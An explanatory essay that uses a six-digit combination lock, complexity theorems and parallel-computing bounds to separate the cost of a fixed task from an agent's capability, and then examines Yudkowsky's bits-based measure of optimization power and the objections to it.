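# Compute, the cost of a fixed task, and the measurement of optimization power

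## What is the difference between the cost of a task and the capability of an agent?

The cost of a task is the amount of some resource, such as computing operations, hours or dollars, that an agent uses to complete it. The capability of an agent is the range of tasks it can complete, and how reliably, within a limit on those resources. Computational resources are usually called *compute*. An agent with more compute can generally do more, which is easily mistaken for completing each task at a lower cost. More compute does sometimes lower the cost of a task, but often the agent has instead finished sooner or taken on a task that used to be out of its range, or the price of machines has fallen.

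A combination lock is enough to pull these apart. The lock has six digits and so 1,000,000 possible codes. Its owner picked the code at random, which makes every code equally likely. An agent tries codes one at a time, never repeats one, and learns nothing from a wrong try except that this code is wrong. The right code is then equally likely to sit at any position in the agent's order, from first to last, and the expected number of tries is the average of those positions:

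$$\frac{1 + 1{,}000{,}000}{2} = 500{,}000.5$$

Opening this lock takes about 500,000 tries, regardless of how many an agent can make. An agent that can make 1,000 tries will almost certainly fail, and one that can make two million will certainly succeed, so their capabilities differ enormously.

### Tasks, algorithms, agents and spending

A *task* consists of some inputs and a standard of success. Here the inputs are the lock and the list of possible codes, and success means an open lock. A *fixed task* keeps both the same while the agent, its budget or its method changes. Using a lock with seven digits would make it a different task, with ten times as many possible codes, even though people would still describe it as opening a lock.

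An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure for doing a task. "Start at 000000 and count upwards" is an algorithm for the lock, and it does as well as any other order because every code is equally likely. Researchers in cryptography call the number of guesses an attacker needs the *guesswork*. Christiansen, Duffy and colleagues (2013) note in *Brute force searching, the typical set and Guesswork* that guesswork is largest when the secret is chosen uniformly at random.

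An *agent* is anything that perceives and acts. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe an agent abstractly as a mapping from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. They describe a physical agent as an architecture (the machinery) plus a program that runs on it. Buying compute normally changes the architecture but not the program. A faster machine that counts upwards from 000000 makes the same tries as a slower one, but makes them sooner. Since the abstract mapping specifies what the agent does at each moment, the faster machine counts as a different agent running the same program.

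*Spending* is the quantity of resources an agent uses on a task, and the figure means little without a unit. Common units are operations, time, money and, for language models, tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. For the lock, the natural unit is the try. At one try per second, 500,000 tries take just under six days. At one cent per 1,000 tries, they cost five dollars. Those conversions hold only for one machine at one price, which is a good reason to count something closer to the task. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes a platform for comparing optimization programs, measures spending by the number of candidate solutions a program tests. It avoids processor time because that varies with the programming language, coding style and machine.

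### Four meanings of "more compute"

The phrase can mean a larger budget for the same program, more machines working at once, computation done in advance, or cheaper hardware. These have quite different effects on the lock.

Raising the limit on tries from 100,000 to 200,000 raises the chance of opening the lock from 10% to 20%. With a limit of 1,000,000 tries, success is certain, so raising the limit further doesn't help. An agent with a limit of two million still stops when the lock opens, after 500,000 tries on average.

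A larger budget per lock does save tries when giving up on a lock means losing the list of codes already eliminated. Suppose a thief has an endless row of such locks, each with its own code, and gives up on any lock after 100,000 tries. The thief makes about 95,000 tries per lock on average and opens one lock in ten, so each open lock takes about 950,000 tries. A thief who stays with each lock until it opens needs an average of 500,000. The saving disappears if the first thief records the codes already tried and comes back later.

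An agent's *reach* is the hardest task it can complete within a stated budget and at a stated reliability. With 500,000 tries at 50% reliability, the agent's reach is a lock with 1,000,000 codes, or six digits. At 90% reliability, the same budget reaches only about 556,000 codes. With 5,000,000 tries at 50% reliability, the reach is 10,000,000 codes, or seven digits. Ten times as many tries adds one digit to the agent's reach, but the six-digit lock still takes as many tries as before.

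Adding machines brings in a distinction between *total work*, the number of operations that all the machines together perform, and *elapsed time*, how long the job takes from start to finish. Give ten machines 100,000 codes each and let them all stop when one succeeds. The expected elapsed time falls from 500,000 seconds to about 50,000, or from nearly six days to about fourteen hours. Total work stays at about 500,000 tries. (It goes up by four or five, because the other machines make one last try alongside the successful one.)

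This depends on someone dividing up the codes. If each of the ten machines instead goes through the whole million in its own random order, they duplicate each other's tries. The expected elapsed time is then about 91,000 seconds and the total work about 909,000 tries, so the job finishes five and a half times faster than on one machine but takes nearly twice as many tries. That may still be worthwhile for someone in a hurry. Teaching notes from the University of Washington recommend accepting more total computation, given enough processors, to shorten the part that must run in sequence. Even when the work is divided cleanly, some of the potential speedup is lost on real hardware. In the University of Alaska Fairbanks lecture page *Speeding up RC5*, a loop that checks 1,000,000 PINs runs a little over 2.5 times as fast when split across four processor cores.

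Adding machines reduces the elapsed time of some tasks more than others. The draft textbook *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms* describes algorithms by their total number of operations and the length of their longest chain of dependent operations. For the lock, that chain is a single try, so a million machines would open it in one second. If ten such locks were on ten doors along a corridor, and each door could be reached only by opening the one before it, no number of machines could get through in under ten seconds. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a related choice for AI agents. The same budget can be used for one long attempt, with room to explore and fix mistakes, or for several shorter attempts, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

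Computation done in advance is harder to account for. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 doors and one code opens all of them. The first door takes about 500,000 tries and every other door takes one. Whether door 700 counts as taking one try or 500,000 depends on whether the search for the code is counted toward it. Spread evenly over all the doors, that search brings the average to about 501 tries per door. Spreading one-time work over every use that benefits from it is called *amortization*, and how much it helps depends on the number of uses. In a warehouse with one door, it saves nothing. Training an AI model is also one-time work. Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, contrasts it with inference compute, the computation a model needs each time it works on a task.

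Cheaper hardware changes the bill and nothing else. If the price of 1,000 tries falls from one cent to half a cent, opening the lock costs two and a half dollars where it used to cost five, and it still takes 500,000 tries. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, keep this apart from better algorithms with a small piece of notation. They write about the training of AI models, though the idea carries over:

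$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*) operations, and the algorithm, represented by *f*<sub>a</sub>, turns those operations into performance *p*. Cheaper hardware changes *f*<sub>h</sub> and a better algorithm changes *f*<sub>a</sub>. Someone who sees only the investment and the performance cannot tell whether the hardware or the algorithm has improved.

### Reading a score curve

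A *score curve* gives an agent's score on a task for each amount of a resource it uses. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, writes it as *s*(*x*), where *x* may be money, tokens or time. The score may be a quantity such as the speed-up of a program, or the probability of success. The curve also gives the least *x* the agent needs to reach a given score. For the million-code lock, where *x* is the number of tries, the curve is the straight line *s*(*x*) = *x* / 1,000,000 up to a million tries, when success is certain, and is flat after that.

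Most curves are less regular. Two agents can have different curves if half of the lock owners now pick one of 1,000 popular codes, each equally often, and the other half pick at random from the remaining 999,000. The list agent tries the popular codes and then stops. The sweep agent tries all 1,000,000 codes in random order.

The list agent's chance of success rises to 50% at 1,000 tries and stays there however large the budget. The sweep agent's chance is only 0.1% at 1,000 tries, but it keeps rising with more tries. It matches the list agent's 50% at 500,000 tries and reaches 100% at 1,000,000.

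One way to compare the agents is to fix the number of tries and compare the heights of their curves. At 1,000 tries the list agent leads by 50% to 0.1%, but at 800,000 the sweep agent leads by 80% to 50%. The other way is to fix the chance of success and compare how many tries each agent needs to reach it. For a 50% chance, the list agent needs 1,000 tries and the sweep agent needs 500,000, which is 500 times as many. For a 60% chance there is no such ratio, because the list agent never reaches 60%, however many tries it gets. Showing that an agent is better on one of these comparisons does not establish that it is better on the other.

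People who compare optimization programs disagree about which reading to prefer. Hansen and colleagues favour the horizontal one, because "ten times faster" means the same thing on every problem, whereas nobody can say in general how much harder it is to get a result twice as good. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr, van den Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, grant that horizontal results are easier to interpret, but point out that vertical ones are always well defined, because every real computation has a limited budget. In a horizontal comparison, an unlucky run may never hit the target, and then someone has to decide how to count it. The objection to vertical comparisons seems weaker when the score is a probability of success, as with the lock, because the difference between 80% and 50% is easy to understand.

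Horizontal comparisons also depend on the chance of success at which they are made. An agent could try the popular codes first and then the rest. Going from the most likely code to the least likely is the best possible order, and it lowers the expected number of tries to about 250,500. The sweep agent needs 500 times as many tries as this agent for a 50% chance of success, but only one and a half times as many for 75%. For 100%, they need the same number, since both must be ready to try every code. This agent's advantage comes from knowing something about lock owners, not from having more compute.

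That gain shifts the whole curve, and the shift can be described as leftward or upward. Pilz and colleagues call the leftward shift, less spending for the same performance, an *access effect*, and the upward shift, more performance for the same spending, a *performance effect*. Giving an unchanged program a larger budget only moves the agent further along its existing curve.

This is less clear for real agents, because an agent may change its plan when it knows how much time or compute it has. METR gives the example of a person who approaches a problem differently with a week to work than with a day. A burglar with one hour would start trying codes at once, while a burglar with a week might spend the first day finding out how people choose them. If the week-long effort were cut off after an hour, it would score lower than an effort planned for one hour, so the score curve would depend on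 the budget the agent expected.

### The two questions

The question about cost is whether giving an agent more compute ever lowers the cost of reaching a given score on a fixed task, or only moves the agent further along its curve so that it can do larger tasks. The question about measurement is how a measure of optimization power, or of intelligence, should account for the number of tries an agent made and the difficulty of the lock it opened. This question arises because a measure can be based on results alone. *Optimization power*, roughly how unlikely a result this good would be by luck, is the same for an agent that opens the lock on its 1,000th try and one that opens it on its 900,000th.

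## Does a larger compute budget make a fixed task cheaper?

A larger compute budget does not by itself reduce the compute a fixed task requires. A program running on a particular machine with a particular input takes a certain number of steps, and the budget only determines whether it finishes.

Computational complexity theory, which studies the resources that computations need, defines the cost of a computation in terms of the program and its input, not the available budget. In *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, Hartmanis and Hopcroft number all possible programs and assign program $i$ a step-counting function $\Phi_i(n)$, the amount of some resource that the program uses on input $n$. The resource can be operations, memory or anything else for which the function meets two conditions. The function must have a value exactly when the program eventually stops on that input,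 and there must be a mechanical way to check whether that value is $m$, for any number $m$. For operations, this check consists of running the program for $m$ steps and seeing whether it stops on the last one.

Programs that use random numbers take longer on some runs than on others, but a higher limit doesn't change the probability of a long or short run. Some programs also read their own budget and adjust to it, like the person in METR's example who works differently with a week than with a day. The budget is part of the input to those programs, so changing it can raise or lower the number of steps. Otherwise, a larger budget reduces the compute a fixed task takes only if the agent uses part of the budget to change the program or the machine.

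### Adding machines

Extra machines could not help much with the corridor of locked doors, where each lock had to wait for the one before. Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, gives a general bound on the time that a given number of machines needs. Let $W$ be the total work, $D$ the number of operations in the longest chain of dependent operations, and $p$ the number of processors. If every operation takes one unit of time, the elapsed time need be no more than

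$$\frac{W}{p} + D$$

The bound follows from counting batches of operations. With unlimited processors, the job would take $D$ rounds, each possibly containing many operations. A machine with $p$ processors can run the same rounds in order, $p$ operations at a time. Each round consists of full batches and at most one partial batch. The whole job therefore has at most $W/p$ full batches and at most $D$ partial ones, so it takes at most $W/p + D$ steps. (Brent's own version is slightly tighter, $D + (W-D)/p$.) Every schedule takes at least $W/p$ steps and at least $D$ steps, so the bound is never more than twice the best possible time.

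Adding up 1,000,000 numbers takes 999,999 additions, regardless of their order or the number of processors. With a running total, each addition has to wait for the one before it. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, leaves only 20 steps that must happen one after another. One processor needs 999,999 units of time. With 1,000 processors, Brent's tighter formula gives about 1,020, and with 100,000 it gives about 30. From 500,000 processors onwards, the time stays at 20.

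Other jobs must be rearranged before they can be split among processors, which can add work. Brent's main result concerns arithmetic expressions, including deeply nested ones such as $a + x(b + y(c + \dots))$, where the outer brackets can't be evaluated until the inner ones have been. Working from the inside out, a nested expression with a million terms takes 999,999 operations in a single chain. Brent shows how to rewrite it so that about three million processors can finish in 79 units of time, which cuts elapsed time by a factor of more than 12,000. But the rewritten expression may need nearly ten million operations, about ten times as many. Brent ignores the time that processors spend fetching data and communicating, which would be a large omission on a real machine with three million processors.

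### Paying in advance

Total work can fall when an agent has to repeat the same kind of task many times. In an unsorted list of 1,000,000 names, an agent has to read from the top to find one, which takes about 500,000 comparisons on average. If the list is sorted, the agent can look at the middle name, discard the half that cannot contain the one it wants, and repeat. This takes about 20 comparisons, because halving a million 20 times leaves a single name. Sorting the list first takes roughly $n \log_2 n$ comparisons, or about 20 million for a million names.

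For a single search, sorting first is a terrible idea, since it takes 40 times as many comparisons as just looking. If the one-time work is $C$ and it reduces the work per search from $a$ to $b$, it pays once the number of searches $N$ satisfies

$$N > \frac{C}{a-b} = \frac{20{,}000{,}000}{500{,}000-20} \approx 40$$

Over 1,000 searches the average, with the sorting included, is about 20,000 comparisons per search. Over a million searches it is 40.

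The size of the budget matters here. Suppose an agent knows only these two methods. With 10 million comparisons it can't sort the list, and it completes about 20 searches. With 30 million it can sort the list and have 10 million left, enough for 500,000 searches. Tripling the budget therefore cuts the average from 500,000 comparisons per search to 60, including the sorting. The reduction comes from the sorting, not directly from the larger budget. An agent with a small budget would also need only 20 comparisons per search if somebody gave it the sorted list.

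Some code-breaking, like training an AI model, is work of this kind. Gwern Branwen notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an attacker who breaks many encryption keys together can spend far less per key than the usual estimate for breaking one.

An agent can also spend compute on looking for a better program, and the same inequality applies, with $C$ as the cost of looking. Suppose the list contains whole numbers between one and a million. The agent can then count how often each number occurs and write the numbers out in order, without comparing any of them. This takes roughly three million simple steps, so sorting pays after about six searches. The trouble is that $C$ is much harder to predict for inventing a method than for using one. Sorting a list always works, whereas a search for a better algorithm may use up the whole budget and find nothing. (Levin's universal search, which runs all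 candidate programs side by side, is a systematic way of doing it.)

### Why a task may have no single cost

If a better program may always turn up, it seems natural to define a task's cost as the compute its best program uses. This definition is useful only for a whole family of inputs, such as all lists of names. For a single input with a known answer, a program can simply print that answer. Similarly, the program that uses the least compute to open a particular lock is the one that enters the right code on its first try. Even for a family of inputs, two theorems create problems for the definition.

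The weaker of the two is the linear speedup theorem, which *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) proves for Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on the squares of a tape according to a finite table of rules. For any program on such a machine, another machine can do the same job in half as many steps. The new machine puts two of the old symbols on each square and keeps track of the neighbouring squares, so it can do in one step what the old machine did in two. Repeating this ten times gives a machine that takes about a thousandth as many steps.

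The machine takes fewer steps, but each step does more work. Each round of pairing squares the number of different symbols the machine has to recognise, so two symbols become four, then 16, then 256. After ten rounds, one square holds 1,024 of the original symbols. Building such a machine would therefore take more hardware. The speedup is also limited for problems that come with an input, because the new machine first has to read the input and repack it.

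Changing the machine can also increase the number of steps by more than a constant factor. Hartmanis and Stearns show that a Turing machine with one tape can imitate one with several tapes, but $T$ steps may become roughly $T^2$. A thousand steps could therefore become around a million.

Manuel Blum's speedup theorem, from 1967, is more troubling, because it applies even after everyone has agreed on a machine and a unit. Choose any computable function $r$, however fast it grows. There is then a computable function $f$ such that, for every program $i$ that computes $f$, another program $j$ also computes $f$ and

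$$\Phi_i(n) \geq r(\Phi_j(n)) \quad \text{for all sufficiently large } n$$

With $r(x) = 2^x$, if the first program takes $2^{1000}$ steps on an input, the second takes at most 1,000. By the same theorem, a third program takes at most about 10 steps where the second takes 1,000, and the sequence never ends. Each comparison holds only for inputs above some size, which may differ for each pair of programs. No program for $f$ is the fastest, so "the cost of computing $f$" has no definite value.

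Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove the theorem by measuring memory. They construct $f$ by going through a list of all programs. Whenever a program uses less than its memory allowance on some input, they make $f$ differ from the program's output on that input, which rules the program out. The allowance shrinks further down the list, so later programs can compute $f$ with far less memory than earlier ones. This is possible because a later program can contain a record of which early programs the construction has already ruled out, so it needn't check them again. A longer record reduces the memory needed, and a longer record is always possible, so the savings never run out, unlike those from the sorted list.

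Nobody can work out in general how long the record has to be, so the proof shows that a better program exists but provides no way to find it. For large speed-ups this is unavoidable. If some procedure could list ever better programs for $f$, then a single program could work through that list, trying each one with a little more memory every time round. That program would need hardly more memory than the best one on the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list contains programs much better than it.

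Hartmanis and Hopcroft illustrate the theorem with two computers, one extremely fast and the other performing one operation every hundred years. For suitable functions, any program on the fast computer is slower than some program on the slow one when the inputs are large enough. This has little bearing on which computer to buy, because the functions are artificial. Hartmanis and Hopcroft also point out that many functions have a program that is best to within a fixed margin. The linear speedup theorem probably matters more in practice, since every published figure for the compute a task requires depends on the choice of unit and machine.

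### What a larger budget does buy

Raising the limit on steps does make new problems solvable. Hartmanis and Stearns gave the first proof of this, now called the time hierarchy theorem. In their version, if one time limit grows faster than the square of another, the larger limit allows some computations that the smaller one doesn't. A later version needs a much smaller difference. Write $\mathrm{DTIME}(t(n))$ for the set of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve within a constant multiple of $t(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the input. If $f$ and $g$ are time limits and $f(n) \log f(n)$ grows more slowly than $g(n)$, then

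$$\mathrm{DTIME}(f(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{DTIME}(g(n))$$

For example, some problems can be solved in $n^3$ steps but not in any constant multiple of $n^2$ steps. One such problem is defined by a program that takes the description of any other program, runs that program on its own description until the smaller limit runs out, and then gives the opposite answer. Every program that keeps to the smaller limit gives a different answer from this one on at least one input, so none of them solves the same problem. The extra factor of $\log f(n)$ covers the work of simulating another program while counting its steps.

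The theorem requires that a machine be able to count off the time limit without using much more time than the limit itself. Ordinary limits such as $n^2$ and $2^n$ meet this condition. The gap theorem, which Hartmanis and Hopcroft also prove, implies that there are limits $t(n)$ that don't meet it and for which allowing $2^{t(n)}$ steps makes no new function computable. They construct these limits so that no program's running time falls between $t(n)$ and $2^{t(n)}$, and a sensible choice of budget would not produce such a limit by accident.

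If an agent can already solve a problem, a larger compute budget lets it solve that problem for larger inputs. How much larger depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with input size. The table compares budgets of one million and one billion steps.

| Steps for an input of size $n$ | Largest input with 1,000,000 steps | Largest input with 1,000,000,000 steps | Effect of 1,000 times more compute |
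|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 times larger |
| $n \log_2 n$ | about 63,000 | about 40 million | about 630 times larger |
| $n^2$ | 1,000 | about 31,600 | about 32 times larger |
| $n^3$ | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times larger |
| $2^n$ | 19 | 29 | 10 units larger |

In the bottom row, 1,000 times more compute hardly seems worth buying.

A better program can help more than a larger compute budget. With a million steps, an agent that replaces an $n^2$ program with an $n \log_2 n$ program can handle inputs of size 63,000, approximately, instead of 1,000. If it kept the old program and had 1,000 times more compute, it could handle inputs of only about 32,000.

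### Do growth rates limit what AI can do?

Some critics of forecasts about very powerful AI have taken the lower rows of this table as a general limit. Branwen quotes two of them. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argues that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs. The writer Ramez Naam points to computational chemistry, where a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s and the problems are still hard. If designing an intelligence is an $n^2$ problem, Naam adds, then an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. (The figure seems to come from $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which is about 70% of 2.)

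Branwen fills in the missing steps of the argument. Most tasks that intelligent agents face belong to hard classes, such as NP-hard problems, for which no known program avoids explosive growth in running time on every input. Agents can therefore solve only small problems of this kind, and even the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Its rewards will also be only slightly larger, and the difference will add up to little in the long run. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks nearly all the premises are doubtful or false.

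The premise about hard classes treats the worst inputs as typical. One hard problem is deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts for $n$ variables, which puts it in the bottom row of the table. But Branwen cites a planning program by Rintanen that solved a problem with 1.46 million variables and over 141 million conditions. Its solution had to meet the same standard as one found by exhaustive search, but the program could find it because the input had structure to exploit.

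Another way to reduce the computation is to accept an approximate answer. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Branwen reports exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. That would be close enough for a delivery company, but finding a nearly shortest route is a different task from finding the shortest one. The original task still requires as much computation as before, and eliminating the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount.

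The reply also concerns constant factors, which growth rates leave out. Two agents can face the same growth rate while one has code and hardware that are thousands of times faster. Branwen suggests that this could let the better agent handle inputs twice or ten times as large. That is right for the polynomial rows of the table but not for $2^n$, where a thousandfold advantage adds only 10 units to the input size and going from size 20 to size 40 takes about a million times more compute. The suggestion that a powerful agent could acquire more computers has the same problem. Both points are weakest in the cases on which Naam and Myhrvold's arguments depend.

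Branwen has a better answer to Naam's calculation about successors. Naam holds compute fixed and finds that each step brings a smaller gain in intelligence. One could instead fix the gain and find that each step needs more compute. These are the vertical and horizontal readings of the same curve, and on the second reading progress can continue as long as the agent can get enough compute. The successor also doesn't have to be less intelligent than its designer, since an AI program could at least copy itself.

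The strongest argument in the reply is that a small advantage can be worth a lot, even if the growth rates are right. As of 2016, the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2882. By the standard rating formula, Komodo could expect to score about 94% against him in a single game. Treating that as its chance of winning each game, Branwen calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages grow in this way when a contest has many rounds or the winner takes most of the prize, but not in every setting. A chemist who needs the exact behaviour of a molecule, for example, has no opponent and gains little from a method that can handle one more electron.

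Chess and Go also show a simpler problem with treating growth rates as limits. Go becomes extremely hard as the board gets larger, but people play it on a 19 by 19 board, where programs now beat them easily. A growth rate describes how the compute a task needs rises with its size, but it doesn't determine how much is needed at any particular size, or whether a human or a machine will be better there. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who similarly argues that if hard problems have no fast general solution, that limits human brains as much as computers, and a machine would only need better rules of thumb than people have.

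So we can't infer a general ceiling on AI from growth rates, but they do limit what more compute can achieve on particular tasks. Opening a combination lock is one such task, because a random code has no structure to exploit and a nearly correct code doesn't open the door.

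## How is optimization power measured in bits?

Entering one random code opens the six-digit lock with a probability of one in a million. Optimization power turns improbabilities of this kind into a score for whatever agent or process brought the result about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, set out the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best by the agent's own lights. It also needs a way to say how large a share of all the outcomes a given group makes up. When there are finitely many outcomes and all are equally likely, counting them is enough:

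$$\text{OP} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}$$

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, X0 to X7, and the agent prefers the higher numbers.

| Outcome achieved | Outcomes at least as good | Share of all outcomes | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 bits |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
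| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because this share can be extremely small. For example, someone who shuffled a book's letters at random a trillion times would still almost certainly not get a play to match Shakespeare's.

A one-in-a-million result comes to 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* quotes a common explanation of that figure, that it would take a million random tries to do as well, and asks what "a million random tries" means. If the tries are independent, it takes a million on average to get one success, but a million tries produce at least one success only about 63% of the time. The score depends only on the probability that a single random draw does as well, not on how many tries the agent made.

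### When scores add

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the scores for independent problems add up. Suppose an agent faces two independent copies of the eight-outcome problem and gets X6 in one and X7 in the other. A random choice would do at least as well with probability 1/4 (2 bits) in the first and 1/8 (3 bits) in the second. The probability of doing at least as well in both is 1/32, which is 5 bits.

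Without independence the sum is wrong. Two locks that share a code take 19.9 bits to open together, not 39.9.

Another condition is that "at least as good" must mean at least as good on each problem separately. An agent that cares only about the total of the two numbers would be just as happy with X7 in the first problem and X6 in the second. Three of the 64 combinations have a total of at least 13, so the pair scores 4.4 bits, less than the 5 bits from adding the separate scores. The gap is wider when the results are lopsided. X7 and X0 score 3 bits and 0 bits separately, but 36 of the 64 combinations have a total of at least 7, so the pair scores only 0.8 bits.

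### From counting to a baseline

Real outcomes are rarely equally likely. The general version of the measure replaces the count with a *baseline distribution* $p$, the probabilities of the outcomes if no optimization took place:

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

The sum runs over every outcome $y$ that the agent likes at least as much as $x$. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several versions of the measure, extends this to actions with uncertain results by taking an average. If $p_a(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ when the agent takes action $a$, then

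$$\text{OP}(a) = \sum_x p_a(x)\,\text{OP}(x)$$

A comment under the review gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits. A robot that succeeded nine times out of ten would average 9.9 bits, because an untidy room is the worst outcome and scores zero.

The average score is zero only when the worst outcome is certain, and it is positive otherwise. If nobody intervenes in the eight-outcome problem and chance picks the outcome, the average is about 1.1 bits. An agent can therefore do worse than chance and still get a positive score.

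Yudkowsky also interprets the score as a measure of how surprising the result would be to someone who believed no optimizer was present. On this reading, a high score is strong evidence that there is one. A commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake with p-values, and the commenter is right. If any optimizer that might be present would score at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though luck would do that well only once in 1,024 times. Deciding whether an optimizer is present requires comparing how probable the actual result is with an optimizer and without one. The score still measures how good a result is relative to the baseline.

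The ordering must also be chosen independently of the result. Otherwise, any sequence of 30 coin flips could count as 30 bits of optimization, because one could imagine a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to count the bits needed to describe the goal. Specifying one sequence of 30 flips takes 30 bits, so an explanation that posits such a mind is no shorter than a list of the flips.

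### More ways to fail

Suppose a program is meant to print the smallest whole number it can, and it prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits, there are ten billion possible numbers, and 0 scores 33 bits. If the printer has room for twenty digits, the same output scores 66 bits. The program is no better, but its score doubles because there are more worse numbers it could have printed. Similarly, if a program looks for the smallest prime above a million, its answer scores more when the allowed answers run up to a trillion than when they stop at a billion.

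The baseline distribution fixes part of this problem. If the printer would show 0 one time in 100 without the program, whatever its width, then 0 scores 6.6 bits on either printer. A sensible baseline also gives impossible outcomes a probability of zero, so they don't affect the score. With a plain count, someone could raise every agent's score by adding a thousand physically impossible outcomes to the bottom of the ranking.

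But if the printer really would print random digits without the program, the wider printer still gives the higher score. A defender of the measure has to accept this, because 0 is a rarer result on that printer. The score doesn't measure how much work the program had to do to get the result.

### Gambles

The bit scores of outcomes that are certain don't combine well into a score for a gamble. Suppose an action leads to X7 or X4 with equal probability. Those outcomes score 3 bits and 1 bit, so the action averages 2 bits, the same as X6. If X7 is worth ten trillion units to the agent and X0 to X6 are worth 0 to 6, the gamble is vastly better than X6, but both score 2 bits. Both would still score 2 bits if X6 were instead worth ten trillion minus one, which would make it vastly better than the gamble.

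Yudkowsky compares his measure to entropy, which suggests another rule. The entropy of a mixture is the average entropy of its parts plus the uncertainty about which part an outcome comes from. This rule would add one bit for the coin toss and give the gamble 3 bits, so a half chance of the best outcome would score the same as a certainty of it.

One could instead treat every gamble as its own outcome and spread the baseline evenly over all gambles. The certainty of X7 is then a single point among infinitely many, so its score is infinite. If averaging still applied, any gamble with a nonzero chance of X7 would also have an infinite score, even one that almost always ended in X0.

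Averaging bits can also rank two actions in the wrong order. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. A safe action always produces the outcome worth 3, for an expected utility of 3 and a score of 0.58 bits. A risky action produces the outcome worth 0 or the one worth 4 with equal probability, for an expected utility of 2 and an average score of 0.79 bits. An agent that maximized its average bits would choose the risky action, although the safe action has the higher expected utility.

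These failures all occur because a preference ordering does not specify how much better one outcome is than another. The same problem arises when outcomes are certain. For example, the second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accepts this limit. In the commenter's view, optimization is movement up an ordering. Choosing between gambles is a separate activity of agents, and only that activity requires a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. Natural selection, for example, produces better-adapted organisms without weighing any gambles. The position is consistent, but it gives no usable score for most decisions people face under uncertainty.

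### Imagining the agent away

The baseline is what would have happened without the agent, which can be hard to specify. A complete description of a world with a robot and a tidy room differs from every complete description of a world without the robot. To say that the "same" outcome could have occurred by chance, we have to ignore every detail, including the robot, except whether the room is tidy. This is easy for a room, but if an agent's presence changes nearly everything, it is unclear which details to keep.

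Removing the agent from one's own beliefs is also difficult. Suppose a friend is driving a visitor to the airport through ten junctions with three exits each. If only one of the 59,049 possible routes leads to the airport, arriving there scores 15.8 bits against a baseline of random turns. The visitor can't predict any single turn, but she is nearly sure that they will arrive, because she expects her friend to correct any wrong turn. By her actual beliefs, arrival therefore scores close to zero. To get the 15.8 bits, she has to remove her friend's competence from her beliefs and keep the rest, which she can do only if she already knows which of those beliefs describe an agent. This makes the measure more useful for scoring a known agent than for finding agents.

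Some critics go further and argue that nothing would surprise someone who knew everything, so no process would count as an optimizer. The reply in the discussion of the tidying robot is that the score compares the actual room with the same room without the robot, and learning more about the robot does not change that comparison. An experimenter could make the comparison by preparing the same messy room twice, putting the robot in one, and looking at both.

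That answers the objection, but in practice the score depends on a probability that is hard to measure. Rooms don't tidy themselves, and the 11 bits came from assuming a 1 in 2,048 chance that one would. If the chance were one in a million, the robot would score 20 bits, and if it were zero, the score would be infinite. Telling these cases apart by experiment would require observing about a million rooms without robots.

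Yudkowsky mentions a version for plans that doesn't require imagining the world without the agent. It compares the expected utility of the chosen plan with that of all the other plans, under some distribution over plans. If that distribution covers only plans the agent could carry out, a prisoner who chooses well among a few options can score as high as a free person. This makes the version better suited to measuring intelligence than influence.

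He also notes that people judging a machine tend to use themselves as the baseline. A solution that looks obvious to a person seems probable, and so unimpressive, even if random search would almost never find it. He thinks this is one reason people say AI has made no progress.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems, and presents the measure as an ideal to compare practical methods with. Others wanted a measure they could use. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) reports that a search through Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which relies on the term, found no formal definition. Someone who had criticized the measure earlier replied there that optimization power is a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", if people don't take it too literally.

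### Bringing in utilities

If orderings carry too little information, the obvious remedy is to use utilities, but a utility function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Multiplying every utility by ten, or adding 100 to every one, changes none of the agent's choices, including its choices between gambles, so it shouldn't change a measure of optimization either.

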